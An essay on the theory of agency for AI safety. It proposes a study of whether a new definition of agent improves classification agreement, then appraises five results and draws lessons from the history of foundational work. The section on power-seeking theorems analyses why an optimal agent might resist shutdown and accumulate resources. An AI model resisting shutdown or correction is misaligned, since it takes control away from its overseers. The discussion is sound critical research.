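No published study appears to have tested whether people classify agents more consistently after they learn a new definition. The nearest research is about how scientists use the concept of representation. *Neural Representation. A Survey-Based Analysis of the Notion* (Vilarroya, 2017) reports a survey of authors in two areas of neuroscience. *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences* (Favela and Machery, 2023) reports a survey of neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers that 736 people completed. Participants in the 2023 survey read about experiments in which part of the brain responded to pictures of faces, then rated how far they agreed with descriptions of its activity, such as that it "represented" the faces or "responded to" them.

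An overwhelming majority of the neuroscientists and psychologists thought that cognition involves representations. But on average, they neither agreed nor disagreed that the brain activity represented the faces, though they readily said that the brain was responding. Their answers clustered around the middle rather than splitting into two camps. Measuring agreement can therefore be misleading, because people who all answer "not sure" agree perfectly.

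Richmond (2023), in a commentary with the same title, replied that concepts have uses other than sorting things into categories. Engineers use fluid mechanics to model traffic without believing that traffic is a fluid, so asking them whether it is one wouldn't show how the concept helps them. A study of agency should therefore ask people to predict as well as classify.

Such a study could use forty newcomers and forty short descriptions of systems, such as a thermostat, an ant colony, a company and a chatbot that can send emails. Someone who hasn't seen the new definition should write the descriptions. The definition might be one that *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adapts from Kenton and colleagues, in which an agent is, roughly, a system that would change its policy if it knew that its decisions affected the world differently. A natural prediction question would then be whether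 a thermostat would start to behave differently if somebody connected it to a cooler instead of a heater.

1. Each person, working alone, classifies twenty systems as "agent", "not an agent" or "unclear", gives reasons, and makes a prediction about each.
2. Half the people, chosen at random, spend an hour on the new definition. The others spend an hour on an older account.
3. Everyone does the same for the other twenty systems. Half of each group gets the two sets in the opposite order, in case one set is harder.
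4. Markers who don't know which lesson a person had, or whether the answers come from before or after it, score the reasons and predictions.

The study would also need to measure agreement, which people who classify AI systems sometimes fail to do. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) records features such as tool use for the systems in 262 papers and gives each paper a confidence label, but it provides no independent estimate of agreement. The confidence labels can't replace that estimate because people can be both confident and confused.

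Raw agreement is not enough either, because people who guess will sometimes give the same answer. The usual correction is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Statistics of this type differ in how they estimate chance agreement, and the difference can be large. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) had three people rate the quality of evidence from various AI studies on 75 items. On average, two raters gave an item the same rating about 73% of the time, but 79% of all ratings fell in the middle category, "proceed with caution". For these ratings, Fleiss' kappa estimates chance agreement at about 64%, which gives a score of 0.24, while Gwet's AC1 estimates it at about 18%, which gives 0.67. Uuk and colleagues describe the first score as fair agreement and the second as substantial.

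Researchers should therefore choose a statistic before they see the data. AC1 is a reasonable choice if most answers are likely to fall in one category, but a bad lesson can inflate it. If everyone learns to call everything an agent, AC1 equals 1, its maximum, while kappa is undefined (0/0). Including rocks and other clear non-agents would expose this error. Choosing systems that are likely to spread the answers evenly across the categories also helps, because the two statistics coincide when the spread is exactly even.

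The main result should be how much more agreement improves among people who learned the new definition than among the rest. If AC1 rose from 0.35 to 0.65 in the first group and from 0.35 to 0.50 in the second, the definition's estimated effect would be 0.15. With so few people and systems, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance, so researchers should report a margin of error.

Even a large improvement wouldn't show that the answers were right, because people can learn to make the same mistake. It also wouldn't show that the definition helps anyone make AI safer, that it would help experienced researchers, who may have more to unlearn, or that the effect lasts. To check whether it lasts, the authors could collect what participants write about agents six months later. Someone who doesn't know which lesson each participant received could then count how often "agent" changes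 its meaning.

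## A worked assessment of recent results about agency

Five results published between 2016 and 2025 show how these checks work in practice. They cover what a reasoner with limited time should believe, why an agent might resist shutdown, which systems count as agents (two results), and what a capable agent must know. These results are unusually prominent, so they are a poor guide to what a typical paper achieves.

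### What to believe before the proof arrives

The axioms of mathematics determine whether the 10^100th digit of pi is a 7. On the standard account, an ideal reasoner must therefore assign a probability of either 0 or 1 to the claim that it is. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit would sensibly say 1 in 10, but on this account that answer is a mistake.

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues model sensible guesses of this kind as prices in an imaginary stock market. Each day, a theorem prover publishes theorems and the market sets a price between $0 and $1 for each mathematical statement. A share is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so its price serves as the statement's probability. The market is a *logical inductor* if no trader with a fast (polynomial-time) strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

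Some statements have no proof or disproof, so traders can't always wait for a payout. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that the definition instead values a trader's shares in every possible world consistent with the theorems published so far. For example, if the prover has shown that P and Q aren't both true, one share in each is worth at most $1 in total.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can run such a market. If someone can quickly generate one provable statement a day, the market's prices for those statements approach $1, even if the proofs take far longer to find. If no fast trader can find a pattern in the digits of pi, the price of the claim that the nth digit is a 7 approaches 10 cents as n grows. These results give a precise meaning to being reasonable about facts that nobody has had time to work out.

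The guarantees apply only in the limit, however. One theorem implies that a logical inductor remains one if we change its prices on any finite number of days. It could price "2 + 2 = 5" at 99 cents for the first billion days, so no experiment could show whether a real system meets the definition. The definition gives researchers who want to build agents from theory a standard to approximate, but it gives those who study trained models only an idea, with no way to test whether a model fits it. The result also covers only part of agency, since the market's prices represent beliefs and nothing in it represents goals.

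### Whether resisting shutdown requires a survival instinct

Some researchers expect intelligent machines to resist shutdown, and others reply that this projects human instincts onto them. Turner, Smith and colleagues made the dispute more precise in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019) by asking what behaviour is best for most goals. They modelled the world as a finite set of states, with actions that move an agent between them. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal agent collects as much reward as possible.

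They define an agent's power in a state s as how well it could do from there, averaged over many reward functions:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward in state s, V(s) is the most reward an agent can collect starting from s, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, determines the weight given to later rewards. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for starting in s, and the factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

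Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that is permanently off stays in one state, so its power is 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can either stay where it is or move to a second state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

The shutdown result rests on a counting argument. Suppose an agent cares about its long-run average reward and can end up permanently in one of three states: off, A or B. Any three different rewards, such as 3, 2 and 1, can be assigned to these states in six ways. "Off" gets the highest reward in two of them, so the best policy avoids shutdown in the other four. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this, and they count reassignments in the same way to define "most" reward functions. In Pac-Man, for instance, most reward functions favour staying alive, although few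 of them resemble the game's usual score.

We can now say that an agent may resist shutdown without a survival instinct, because shutdown closes off its other options. But the theorems by Turner and colleagues cover only optimal agents in finite environments that the agents can observe completely. Turner and colleagues conjecture that such agents tend to accumulate resources at others' expense, but don't prove it.

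*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) shows that the prediction about shutdown depends heavily on what "most" means. It imagines adding "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If we add 97 sheep-counting states to the three-state example, one of them gets the highest reward in 97% of the reassignments. The reasoning behind the prediction that agents will resist shutdown now implies that most agents will count sheep for ever. If that is right, the danger is easy to remove. But it may be wrong because a sensible agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally. In that case, we can't treat every reassignment as equally likely, and the prediction about shutdown fails too.

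This is a strong objection to reading "most reward functions" as "most systems that people will build". Turner and colleagues note that some reassignments may be more likely than others, and that designers try to choose good rewards. The objection doesn't affect the narrower conclusion about survival instincts. It would also have been hard to state so precisely before the theorem existed, which is some evidence that the theorem made people less confused.

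Turner himself has doubts about the focus on optimal policies. On the AI risk podcast AXRP in 2021, he called maximising an objective "an unnatural or improper frame" for alignment. He later concluded that the paper treats reward as a trained system's goal, when it is a signal that shapes the system during training. A system may finish training with other goals, in which case the optimal policy for its reward function is a poor guide to what it will do. Turner has since added warnings to the paper, though a reader pointed out that the title can still give the impression that it proves a core argument for AI risk. Turner still thinks the theorems are informative about systems that have their own goals and plan how to achieve them.

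*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli) replaces the assumption of optimality with *retargetability*, which is roughly how easily someone can redirect a system's behaviour by changing a parameter such as its reward function. The theorems cover agents that settle for a good enough outcome and some agents trained with rewards. This brings the result closer to real systems, but Thorstad thinks many of his criticisms also apply to the follow-up theorems.

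### Which systems count as agents

We can describe even a rock as maximising some utility function, so a useful definition of an agent needs something more. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. A company is an agent on this definition because it would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to them. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly isn't an agent, since it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

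Their simplest example is a mouse on ice that can go left or right. It ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

compared with 0.3 if it chooses left. Now suppose an experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left, and lets the mouse find out. The two chances swap and the mouse should go left. It should also change direction if the ice gets so slippery that it usually ends up on the wrong side. But if the experimenter makes the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, the mouse has no reason to respond to the ice. This shows that it cared about its position only as a means of getting cheese.

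Kenton and colleagues turn this into a procedure that identifies a system's decisions and goals, and they prove that it gives the right answer under five assumptions. The strictest are that agents always respond optimally, and that an experimenter can change how any part of the system works and let the agents know. Each part has a second variable for how it works, and the basic procedure checks every ordered pair of variables. The mouse example has three parts and therefore 30 pairs, while a system with 100 parts has 39,800, although faster methods exist. Kenton and colleagues worked through their examples by reasoning rather than by running experiments on trained systems.

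One example in *Discovering Agents* corrects a safety argument from an earlier paper with which it shares an author. The earlier paper proposed that a recommender system should aim for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of actual clicks, so that it would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. *Discovering Agents* shows that this depends on where the model comes from. If the model learned from past clicks, the system's policy still depends on how recommendations change people's opinions. This result is directly useful to anyone who has to check a particular design. However, the procedure has known failures, such as treating a human and a robot assistant with the same goal as a single agent.

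It also classifies an existing thermostat as not an agent, because the thermostat doesn't adapt if somebody connects it to a cooler instead of a heater. But it counts the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, because the designers would have built the thermostat differently if they had known about the cooler. Similarly, a policy that stops learning after training is generally not an agent, while the training process is. A language model with fixed weights may be a harder case, since it can change its behaviour when told that the world has changed.

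Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every verdict about agency depends on choices like where to draw the line around the thermostat. They start from a standard account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. Judging each property requires a choice:

- *Boundary*: a stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings.
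- *Source of action*: the answer can depend on which variables somebody includes in a causal model, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge.
- *Goal*: a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° can be said to have the goal of setting it to 20°.
- *Adaptation*: a fixed rule for choosing actions is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if only a change in the rule counts.

They call a set of such choices a *reference frame*, and conclude that any measurement of agency is relative to one.

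This result does badly on exactness. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is philosophical, with no mathematical definition of a frame and no formal proof. They also call the choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. Speed is relative to a frame too, but physicists can convert a speed from one frame to another, and some frames are better than others for a given problem. The claim about the source of action is only that *some* systems get different verdicts under different plausible choices, so someone planning a holiday may still be an agent in every frame anybody would seriously use.

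The paper is still useful for settling arguments. Two people who disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent can check whether one of them is counting its designers as part of the system. Anyone who drafts a law about AI agents has to say explicitly whether the designers count, because otherwise companies will decide.

### What a capable agent must know

Researchers have long disagreed about whether a flexible agent needs a model of the world or can manage with good reactions. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent is reasonably good at a wide enough range of goals that take several steps, anyone who can see which actions it chooses for different goals can work out how its environment behaves. This is more informative than the older "good regulator theorem", which is often taken to show that such an agent needs a model. The paper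 points out that a controller that does the same thing in every situation can count as a "model" under that theorem.

Suppose that pressing a button opens a door 30% of the time. A robot knows this but an observer doesn't. The observer gives the robot a choice of two ways to succeed, and it has to commit to one with its first action. It can press a green switch and then get the door to open *at most* k times in ten presses of the button, or press a red switch and then get the door to open *more than* k times. The robot can't change how often the door opens, so it should pick whichever outcome is likelier:

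| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Better switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | Red |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Red |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Red |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Green |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Green |

The observer sees the robot change to green at k = 3, and estimates that the door opens 3/10 of the time.

The method also works if the robot makes mistakes. Suppose we know only that its chance of success is always at least half of the best possible chance. It might then choose wrongly at k = 2, because 0.38 is more than half of 0.62, or at k = 3, because 0.35 is more than half of 0.65. It can't choose wrongly at k = 1 or k = 4. So it must first choose green at k = 2, 3 or 4, and the observer's estimate will be between 0.2 and 0.4.

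In general, if p is the true probability, Richens and colleagues prove that the error is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Here n is the number of steps in the goal, and δ is the largest proportion by which the agent's chance of success falls short of the best possible. Ten presses make 21 steps, one for the switch and two for each press, because the robot has to reach the button and then get the right outcome. With p = 0.3 and δ = 0.5, the error is at most about 0.2 by the formula. For any δ below 1, the bound approaches zero as the goals get longer.

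By contrast, Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent need not have learned any of the probabilities if it cares only about the next step. If all of such an agent's actions have the same effects, any choice is optimal, so an observer can't infer those effects from its choices.

The theorem is less surprising than the paper's title suggests, because the goals in the proof are close to questions about probabilities. It also shows only that the agent's choices contain enough information to construct a model, not that the agent uses one to plan. Even so, it goes beyond older theorems that assign beliefs to an agent from its choices. Those theorems can sometimes assign beliefs to an agent that acts at random, whereas Richens and colleagues recover facts about the actual environment.

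They also tested a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience, with ten agents for each amount. With goals of length up to 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for the least experienced agents and 0.034 for the most experienced. For the most experienced agents, raising the maximum length from 10 to 50 cut the error from 0.066 to 0.034, but raising it from 100 to 600 only cut it from 0.032 to 0.031, presumably because the agents' own knowledge was imperfect. The method worked even though the agents failed completely on some goals, which violates an assumption of the theorem.

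However, every agent in the experiment learned an explicit model and planned with it. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a model from behaviour, but not that it would find one in an agent not designed to have one.

The theorem also assumes that the environment is finite, unchanging and fully visible, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. Two papers relax some of the theorem's assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) derives a similar conclusion for agents that do well on average across a family of prediction tasks. This average-case condition fits trained systems better, because they often do well overall but fail badly at particular tasks.

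The theorem gives people who study trained models a reason to look for world models inside them, and a method that requires only the models' behaviour. It has also interested people who build more capable agents. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the proof that general agents must have learned world models, and argues that world modelling is a "crucial missing piece" on the way to such agents. People who fear that theory will speed up AI worry about this kind of use. The effect is probably small, because the theorem implies that capable agents learn a world model anyway, and so gives only a weak reason to build one separately.

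The term "world model" is becoming ambiguous too. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), people now use it for video generators and learned simulators as well as for models that predict what happens next. The theorem covers only the probability of each next state.

### Where judges should agree

The table compares the five results. The last column uses the three plans from the earlier discussion of shared goals: building agents from theory, understanding trained models, and halting development.

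| Result | What a reader can now say | Distance from real systems | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical induction | What makes a guess about an unproved statement reasonable | Very large: no finite test can show that a system qualifies | Mainly those who build from theory |
| Power-seeking theorems | Resisting shutdown doesn't require a survival instinct | Large for optimal agents, smaller for the sequel | Mainly those who want a halt |
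| Causal definition of agents | An agent would adapt if its actions had different effects | Moderate for small systems, large for complicated ones | Those who study trained models or check designs |
| World-model theorem | Success at many long goals reveals knowledge of the environment | Moderate, and shrinking with the 2026 extensions | Those who study trained models, and also those who build more capable ones |
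| Frame-dependence | Which choices lie behind a disagreement about agency | Small, because it applies to any system, but it makes no predictions | All three, as a check on their definitions |

People with rival plans should agree about the middle two columns. Regardless of anyone's views on AI risk, the power-seeking theorems don't show how likely a trained system is to resist shutdown, Abel and colleagues have no formal definition of a frame, and the agents in the world-model experiment already had models. Judges should also agree about some improvements. A theorem that reaches the same conclusion from weaker assumptions is better for every plan, unless it is much harder to understand.

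Researchers who disagree about the eventual use of this work can't be expected to agree on which result is best. Someone who builds agents from theory could reasonably rank logical induction first, because it replaced an account of ideal reasoning that no real reasoner can satisfy. Someone who studies trained models might prefer the world-model theorem and rank logical induction last because they can't test it. A campaigner for a halt may find the power-seeking theorems most useful, but has a strong incentive to overstate them. The same campaigner might accept every step of the world-model theorem's proof and still think the theorem does net harm.

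### One concept or several

We can check whether these results describe the same thing by applying them to a delivery robot that has finished learning. It can reach any address in the city, but it couldn't adapt if someone reversed its steering. Kenton and colleagues would say that the robot by itself isn't an agent. Richens and colleagues would treat it as one, because it succeeds at many different goals. Turner and colleagues study agents that maximise a single reward function, so whether the robot could switch goals wouldn't matter to them. Logical induction covers only the robot's beliefs, and Abel and colleagues would ask whether we were including its training.

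These verdicts are compatible because they come from different tests. Kenton and colleagues change how the world works and see whether the system adapts, while Richens and colleagues change the goal and see whether the system still succeeds. A system can pass either test without passing the other. The mouse, for example, might find cheese however slippery the ice was but have no interest in anything else, in which case it would pass only the first test.

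Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to a wide range of changes in the environment requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing a wide range of goals. Suppose that whenever one light in a room is on, another is too. An agent can plan well by knowing that they go together, but if somebody might rewire one, the agent also needs to know which light controls the other.

The theorems can't simply be combined, either, because the shutdown result requires a state the agent can never leave, while the world-model theorem assumes no such state exists. An argument that general agents will understand their environment and resist shutdown needs a further result that covers both.

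A more unified theory is still possible. *Math for AI safety* (2026) compares the view that agents maximise utility with the view that they are active predictors, and describes both using a world model, beliefs and a policy. But shared vocabulary is weaker evidence than the agreement between Church and Turing about computability, because the research groups haven't worked independently. Jonathan Richens, for example, is an author of three of the five papers.

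For now, the results seem to describe several concepts that share one word. Separating them is still progress, as it was when Carnap separated two meanings of "confirm". Researchers can now say that the delivery robot is flexible about goals but doesn't adapt to changes in the world, and then work out which of those facts matters for safety, instead of arguing about whether the robot is an agent.

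A funder who wants people to be "less confused about agency" should ask which concept a proposal is meant to clarify. This question could become unnecessary if someone proved that, in trained systems, flexibility about goals usually comes with the ability to adapt, since one concept might then be enough for most purposes.

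## What past foundational work shows about unforeseen uses

Nobody can yet show that any of these results makes AI safer, so people who defend research on agency often appeal to history. In a published conversation with Elizabeth, Alex Altair says he thinks agent foundations will get a shared framework when somebody publishes a definition that readers recognise as right, as he believes happened with Alan Turing's theory of computation and Claude Shannon's theory of information. Nate Soares cites Archimedes, who did useful work in calculus by intuition thousands of years before anyone could teach it as a formal method.

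These are all successes, so to learn much from them we need to know what their authors were trying to do and compare them with foundational programmes that missed their aim, such as Lord Kelvin's attempt to explain atoms as knots.

### Turing and the decision problem

By 1928, logicians could test any formula built from "and", "or", "not" and "if" by writing out every combination of true and false. A formula with n basic statements needs 2ⁿ lines, which is tedious but takes no ingenuity. David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann wanted an equally mechanical method for a richer logic that also includes "for all" and "there is". They called this the main problem of mathematical logic and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), expected somebody to solve it.

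A logician can show that a method exists by presenting one, but to prove that none exists, they must first define exactly what counts as a method. Informally, a method was a finite list of exact instructions that a person could follow with pencil and paper, without insight, and finish in a finite number of steps.

Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, made the idea of calculating by fixed rules exact by asking what a person can do when calculating on paper. The person writes symbols in squares, using only finitely many kinds of symbol, because with infinitely many some would be too alike to tell apart. The person can take in only a few squares at a glance, which is why nobody can see at once whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. For similar reasons, Turing allowed only finitely many "states of mind". At each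 step, the state of mind and the symbols in view determine which symbol to change or where to look next. To avoid relying on states of mind, he also imagined someone who stops after every step and leaves a note explaining how to continue. A simple machine with a paper tape can do everything this person does.

With that definition, Turing could adapt Cantor's argument about infinite decimals. Suppose all the machines that print 0s and 1s forever are in a list. Taking the first digit from the first machine, the second digit from the second machine, and so on, then swapping every 0 and 1, gives a sequence that no machine on the list prints. But a machine could print that sequence if it could determine which machines belong on the list, so no machine can determine this. Turing then proved that a method for solving Hilbert and Ackermann's problem would also answer a closely related question that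 no machine can answer. Hilbert and Ackermann had to drop their prediction from the next edition of their book, in 1938.

Alonzo Church had published the same conclusion a few months earlier, using a definition based on repeated substitution in formulas. Turing outlined a proof that the two definitions were equivalent. Exactness and theorems gave logicians no reason to prefer one over the other, but Kurt Gödel regarded Church's proposal as "thoroughly unsatisfactory" and seems to have accepted it only after he saw Turing's. Church wrote that Turing's definition made the connection with the ordinary idea immediately evident. Experts could therefore judge the definition without knowing of any use for it, and Turing's justification for each assumption persuaded them.

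Hardly anyone else noticed the paper. *Turing's Pre-War Analog Computers* (Corry, 2017) reports that only two people asked for copies and few came to hear Turing lecture on it at Princeton. When John von Neumann recommended Turing for a fellowship in 1937, he praised his work on almost periodic functions and continuous groups. Anyone judging the paper by its number of readers that year would have concluded that it was a failure.

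### Whether Turing wanted to build better computers

Altair writes in *Agent foundations* that Turing wanted to understand computation "so that we could actually build better computers". Turing's 1936 paper doesn't support this. In it, he studies which numbers people can calculate by finite means and applies his results to Hilbert and Ackermann's problem, and he uses "computer" to mean a person who calculates.

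Turing designed two calculating devices before the Second World War. One was an electric multiplier for work on codes. The other would have calculated sums connected with the Riemann hypothesis, and he modelled it on a machine in Liverpool that used pulleys to predict tides. Corry points out that neither device drew on the 1936 paper's universal machine, which can imitate any other machine when given a description of it. Turing said he could think of no use for the second device outside the problem he designed it for.

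Turing may have been privately interested in building a universal machine as early as the 1930s. Max Newman, who had taught him, recalled in 1954 that he was, and the philosopher Jack Copeland agrees. But Newman was writing after computers existed, and Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges suspects the interest was there but found no direct evidence of it.

Turing's paper also probably did little for the first engineers. Haigh (2014), in *Actually, Turing Did Not Invent the Computer*, traces the first wave of modern computers to a 1945 report by von Neumann on a machine called EDVAC. He thinks the report would have been the same if Turing had never written his paper, except perhaps for some notation. Turing noted that his tape was impractical because the time to reach a symbol grows with the amount stored.

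The paper's main use came in the 1950s, about 20 years after it was published. Haigh explains that people who worked with computers wanted universities to accept their subject as a discipline, and for that they needed a theory of their own. Turing's paper gave them one. It implies, for instance, that nobody can write a program that detects every endless loop in other programs. These people had a different aim from Turing's, and they used his paper mostly to think about computers rather than to build them.

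### Shannon's limits

Shannon, by contrast, knew what his theory was for. He worked at Bell Laboratories, where engineers had many ways to send a signal but no general account of what they were sending. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, set meaning aside and treated a message as one choice from a set of possible messages. If the possible messages have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the average information in a message, in bits, is

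H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

If a weather station reports sun half the time, cloud a quarter of the time, and rain and snow an eighth of the time each, then H is 1.75. If the station sends 0 for sun, 10 for cloud, 110 for rain and 111 for snow, it uses an average of 1.75 digits per report, instead of the 2 it would use if every code had the same length. Shannon proved that no code can use fewer than H digits on average, and that codes for long enough messages can get as close to H as anyone likes.

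He also proved that a noisy channel has a capacity. Below it, a sender can make errors as rare as they like by using suitable codes, and above it, nobody can. For a common type of noise, a channel of bandwidth W has a capacity of

W log₂(1 + signal power / noise power) bits per second.

A telephone line with a bandwidth of 3,000 hertz and a signal 1,000 times as strong as the noise can carry about 30,000 bits per second.

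In the conversation with Elizabeth, Altair stresses that Shannon derived his measure from intuitively satisfying axioms, and says everyone who read the paper was "immediately deconfused". But Shannon called the axioms "in no way necessary" to the theory and wrote that the real justification for his definitions would lie in their implications. Readers also took longer to appreciate the paper than Altair suggests. Pierce (1973), in *The Early Days of Information Theory*, recalls that most papers published on the subject up to 1950 had nothing to do with what Shannon had done. The mathematician Joseph Doob wrote in a review that it wasn't always clear whether Shannon's "mathematical intentions are honorable". Mathematicians began to accept the work in about 1953, when others published more rigorous proofs.

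Pierce had worked alongside Shannon and seen engineers try to use the theory. They had hoped to solve particular problems by routine calculation, but this usually failed when a problem was serious. He thought some of them gained "wisdom rather than knowledge". Ingenious people stopped inventing the communication equivalent of perpetual motion machines, and learned that nearly error-free transmission over a noisy line was possible. This is the best historical example of what Soares hopes deconfusion will do, since the theory stopped people from pursuing nonsense even where they couldn't use it to work out what to build.

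Finding practical codes that came close to Shannon's limit took much longer. He had shown that good codes exist by considering randomly chosen ones, which are too hard to decode to be useful in practice. Costello and Forney (2006) describe the half-century search in *Channel Coding*. The algebraic methods that dominated its first couple of decades turned out to be the wrong approach, at least for the most studied type of channel.

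Throughout that time, however, engineers could measure how much more energy they were using than the theoretical minimum. Without any coding, a sender who tolerates one wrong bit in 100,000 uses about 13 times the minimum energy per bit. The codes that Shannon's colleague Richard Hamming published in 1950 save at most about half of that energy. Engineers who disagreed about which type of code would work best could still agree on these figures.

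The theory's success also led people to use it where nobody had shown that it applied. In *The Bandwagon* (1956), Shannon complained that researchers in biology, psychology, economics and other fields were borrowing words like "information" and "entropy". He expected some of these applications to work, but said that each would require the slow work of forming hypotheses and testing them by experiment. For instance, it would take experiments, not a theorem, to show that people sometimes behave like ideal decoders. Likewise, anyone who applies a theorem about ideal agents to a language model needs experiments to show that the theorem holds there.

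### Hardy's harmless numbers

Hardy (1940), in *A Mathematician's Apology*, took comfort in believing that "real mathematics has no effects on war". He wrote that nobody had found a warlike use for number theory or was likely to for many years. According to a 1942 review in MacTutor's *Reviews of G H Hardy's Apology*, Hardy was already famous for saying that all good mathematics is useless.

In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman described a new kind of cipher, in which anyone could lock a message using a public key but only the recipient could unlock it. A year later, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman built one out of number theory. (Clifford Cocks had found essentially the same method in 1973 at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, which kept it secret until 1997.)

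In a toy version, the recipient picks two primes, 3 and 11, and publishes their product, 33, along with an exponent, also 3. To send the message 4, the sender calculates 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The recipient raises 31 to a secret power, 7, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. The power 7 works because 3 × 7 is one more than (3 − 1) × (11 − 1), and a theorem that Leonhard Euler published in 1763 guarantees that the recipient gets the original message back. Anyone who can split 33 into 3 and 11 can find the secret power, so in practice people choose primes with hundreds of digits, which makes splitting the product too slow.

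Euler's theorem guarantees that the intended recipient can read an RSA message, but it doesn't show that factoring is slow. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman had no proof that it was. They relied on mathematicians' failure to find a fast way to factor large numbers after three centuries of trying. They also needed Diffie and Hellman's question, which nobody had asked in public before 1976, and computers that could handle enormous numbers.

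Number theory turned out to be useful, but that doesn't mean the best number theory did. By 1940, students learned Euler's theorem early on. A committee that ranked results by depth and beauty, as Hardy would have wanted, would hardly have put it near the top.

### Programmes that missed their aim

Kelvin proposed in 1867, after seeing Peter Guthrie Tait demonstrate smoke rings that bounced off each other, that atoms were vortices in the ether, a fluid that physicists thought filled space. The theory had much in its favour. Hermann von Helmholtz had proved in 1858 that a vortex ring in a frictionless fluid can neither form nor disappear, which would explain why atoms last. Vortices with different knots could be different elements, and their vibrations could explain why each element gives off light of particular colours. James Clerk Maxwell, a leading physicist, wrote in 1875 that the vortex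 ring met more of the conditions for an atom than any earlier proposal.

Tait began to compile a table of knots partly because Kelvin had proposed that atoms were knotted vortices in the ether, and Tait hoped the table would lead to a table of elements. But Kelvin could not show that the vortices were stable, and he had lost faith in the theory by about 1890. Physicists later gave up the ether as well. Tait's table did nothing for chemistry, but mathematicians kept working on it because they wanted to know which of his knots were really different. In the 1980s, more than a century after Tait began, biologists used the resulting mathematics to study how enzymes cut and rejoin tangled DNA.

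Catastrophe theory began with a real theorem. In a book published in 1972, René Thom studied systems that settle into a state of lowest "potential", as a ball settles at the bottom of a bowl. He argued that if at most four factors control such a system, its sudden jumps typically come in only seven basic forms. One of them appears in systems that come to rest where

x³ − 3x − b = 0.

Here x describes the state and b is a factor that someone slowly increases. If b starts below −2, x is negative. As b approaches 2, x rises to −1, and then it jumps to 2. If b then falls, x doesn't jump back until b reaches −2.

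Christopher Zeeman applied this type of model to frightened dogs that suddenly attack, to stock market crashes and to prison riots, and journalists compared the theory to Newton's calculus. Raphael Zahler and Hector Sussmann objected in 1977 that many of these models used quantities nobody had measured and came with little reason to think the theorem's assumptions held. Most of the applications in social science faded, but physicists made good use of the theorem itself, for example to explain the bright lines sunlight makes on the bottom of a swimming pool.

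Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz wanted a language in which people could settle disputes by calculation. In 1679 he experimented with assigning numbers to concepts. If "animal" is 2 and "rational" is 3, then "human", meaning rational animal, is their product, 6. "Every human is rational" is true because 3 divides 6. The scheme had trouble with negative statements, and he never found the list of simple concepts that it needed.

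Leibniz may have anticipated modern logic more than he caused it, although people often present him as its ancestor. Most of his papers on logic stayed unpublished for more than a century, and George Boole apparently worked out his algebra of logic in the 1840s without knowing of them. Gottlob Frege, however, did have Leibniz's project in mind when he devised a formal language in 1879. Once logicians had an exact language, Church and Turing used it to prove that calculation can't settle every question, even in pure logic.

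### What the early signs were worth

| Work | Original aim | What contemporaries could judge | Later use | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computability, 1936 | Settle the decision problem | Whether the definition matched pencil-and-paper calculation | A theory for computer science | About 20 years |
| Information theory, 1948 | Find the limits of communication | The proofs, and how far existing systems fell short | Codes close to the limit | About 50 years, with clearer thinking sooner |
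| Euler's theorem, 1763 | Understand whole numbers | The proof | Public-key cryptography | Over 200 years |
| Vortex atoms, 1867 | Explain the elements | Whether the vortices were stable and fitted the evidence | Knot theory, then the study of DNA | Over 100 years |
| Catastrophe theory, 1972 | Explain sudden changes of form | The theorem, and whether anyone could test the models | Optics and mechanics | A few years |
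| Leibniz's language, 1679 | Settle disputes by calculation | Very little, as he published little of it | Partly anticipated formal logic | About 200 years |

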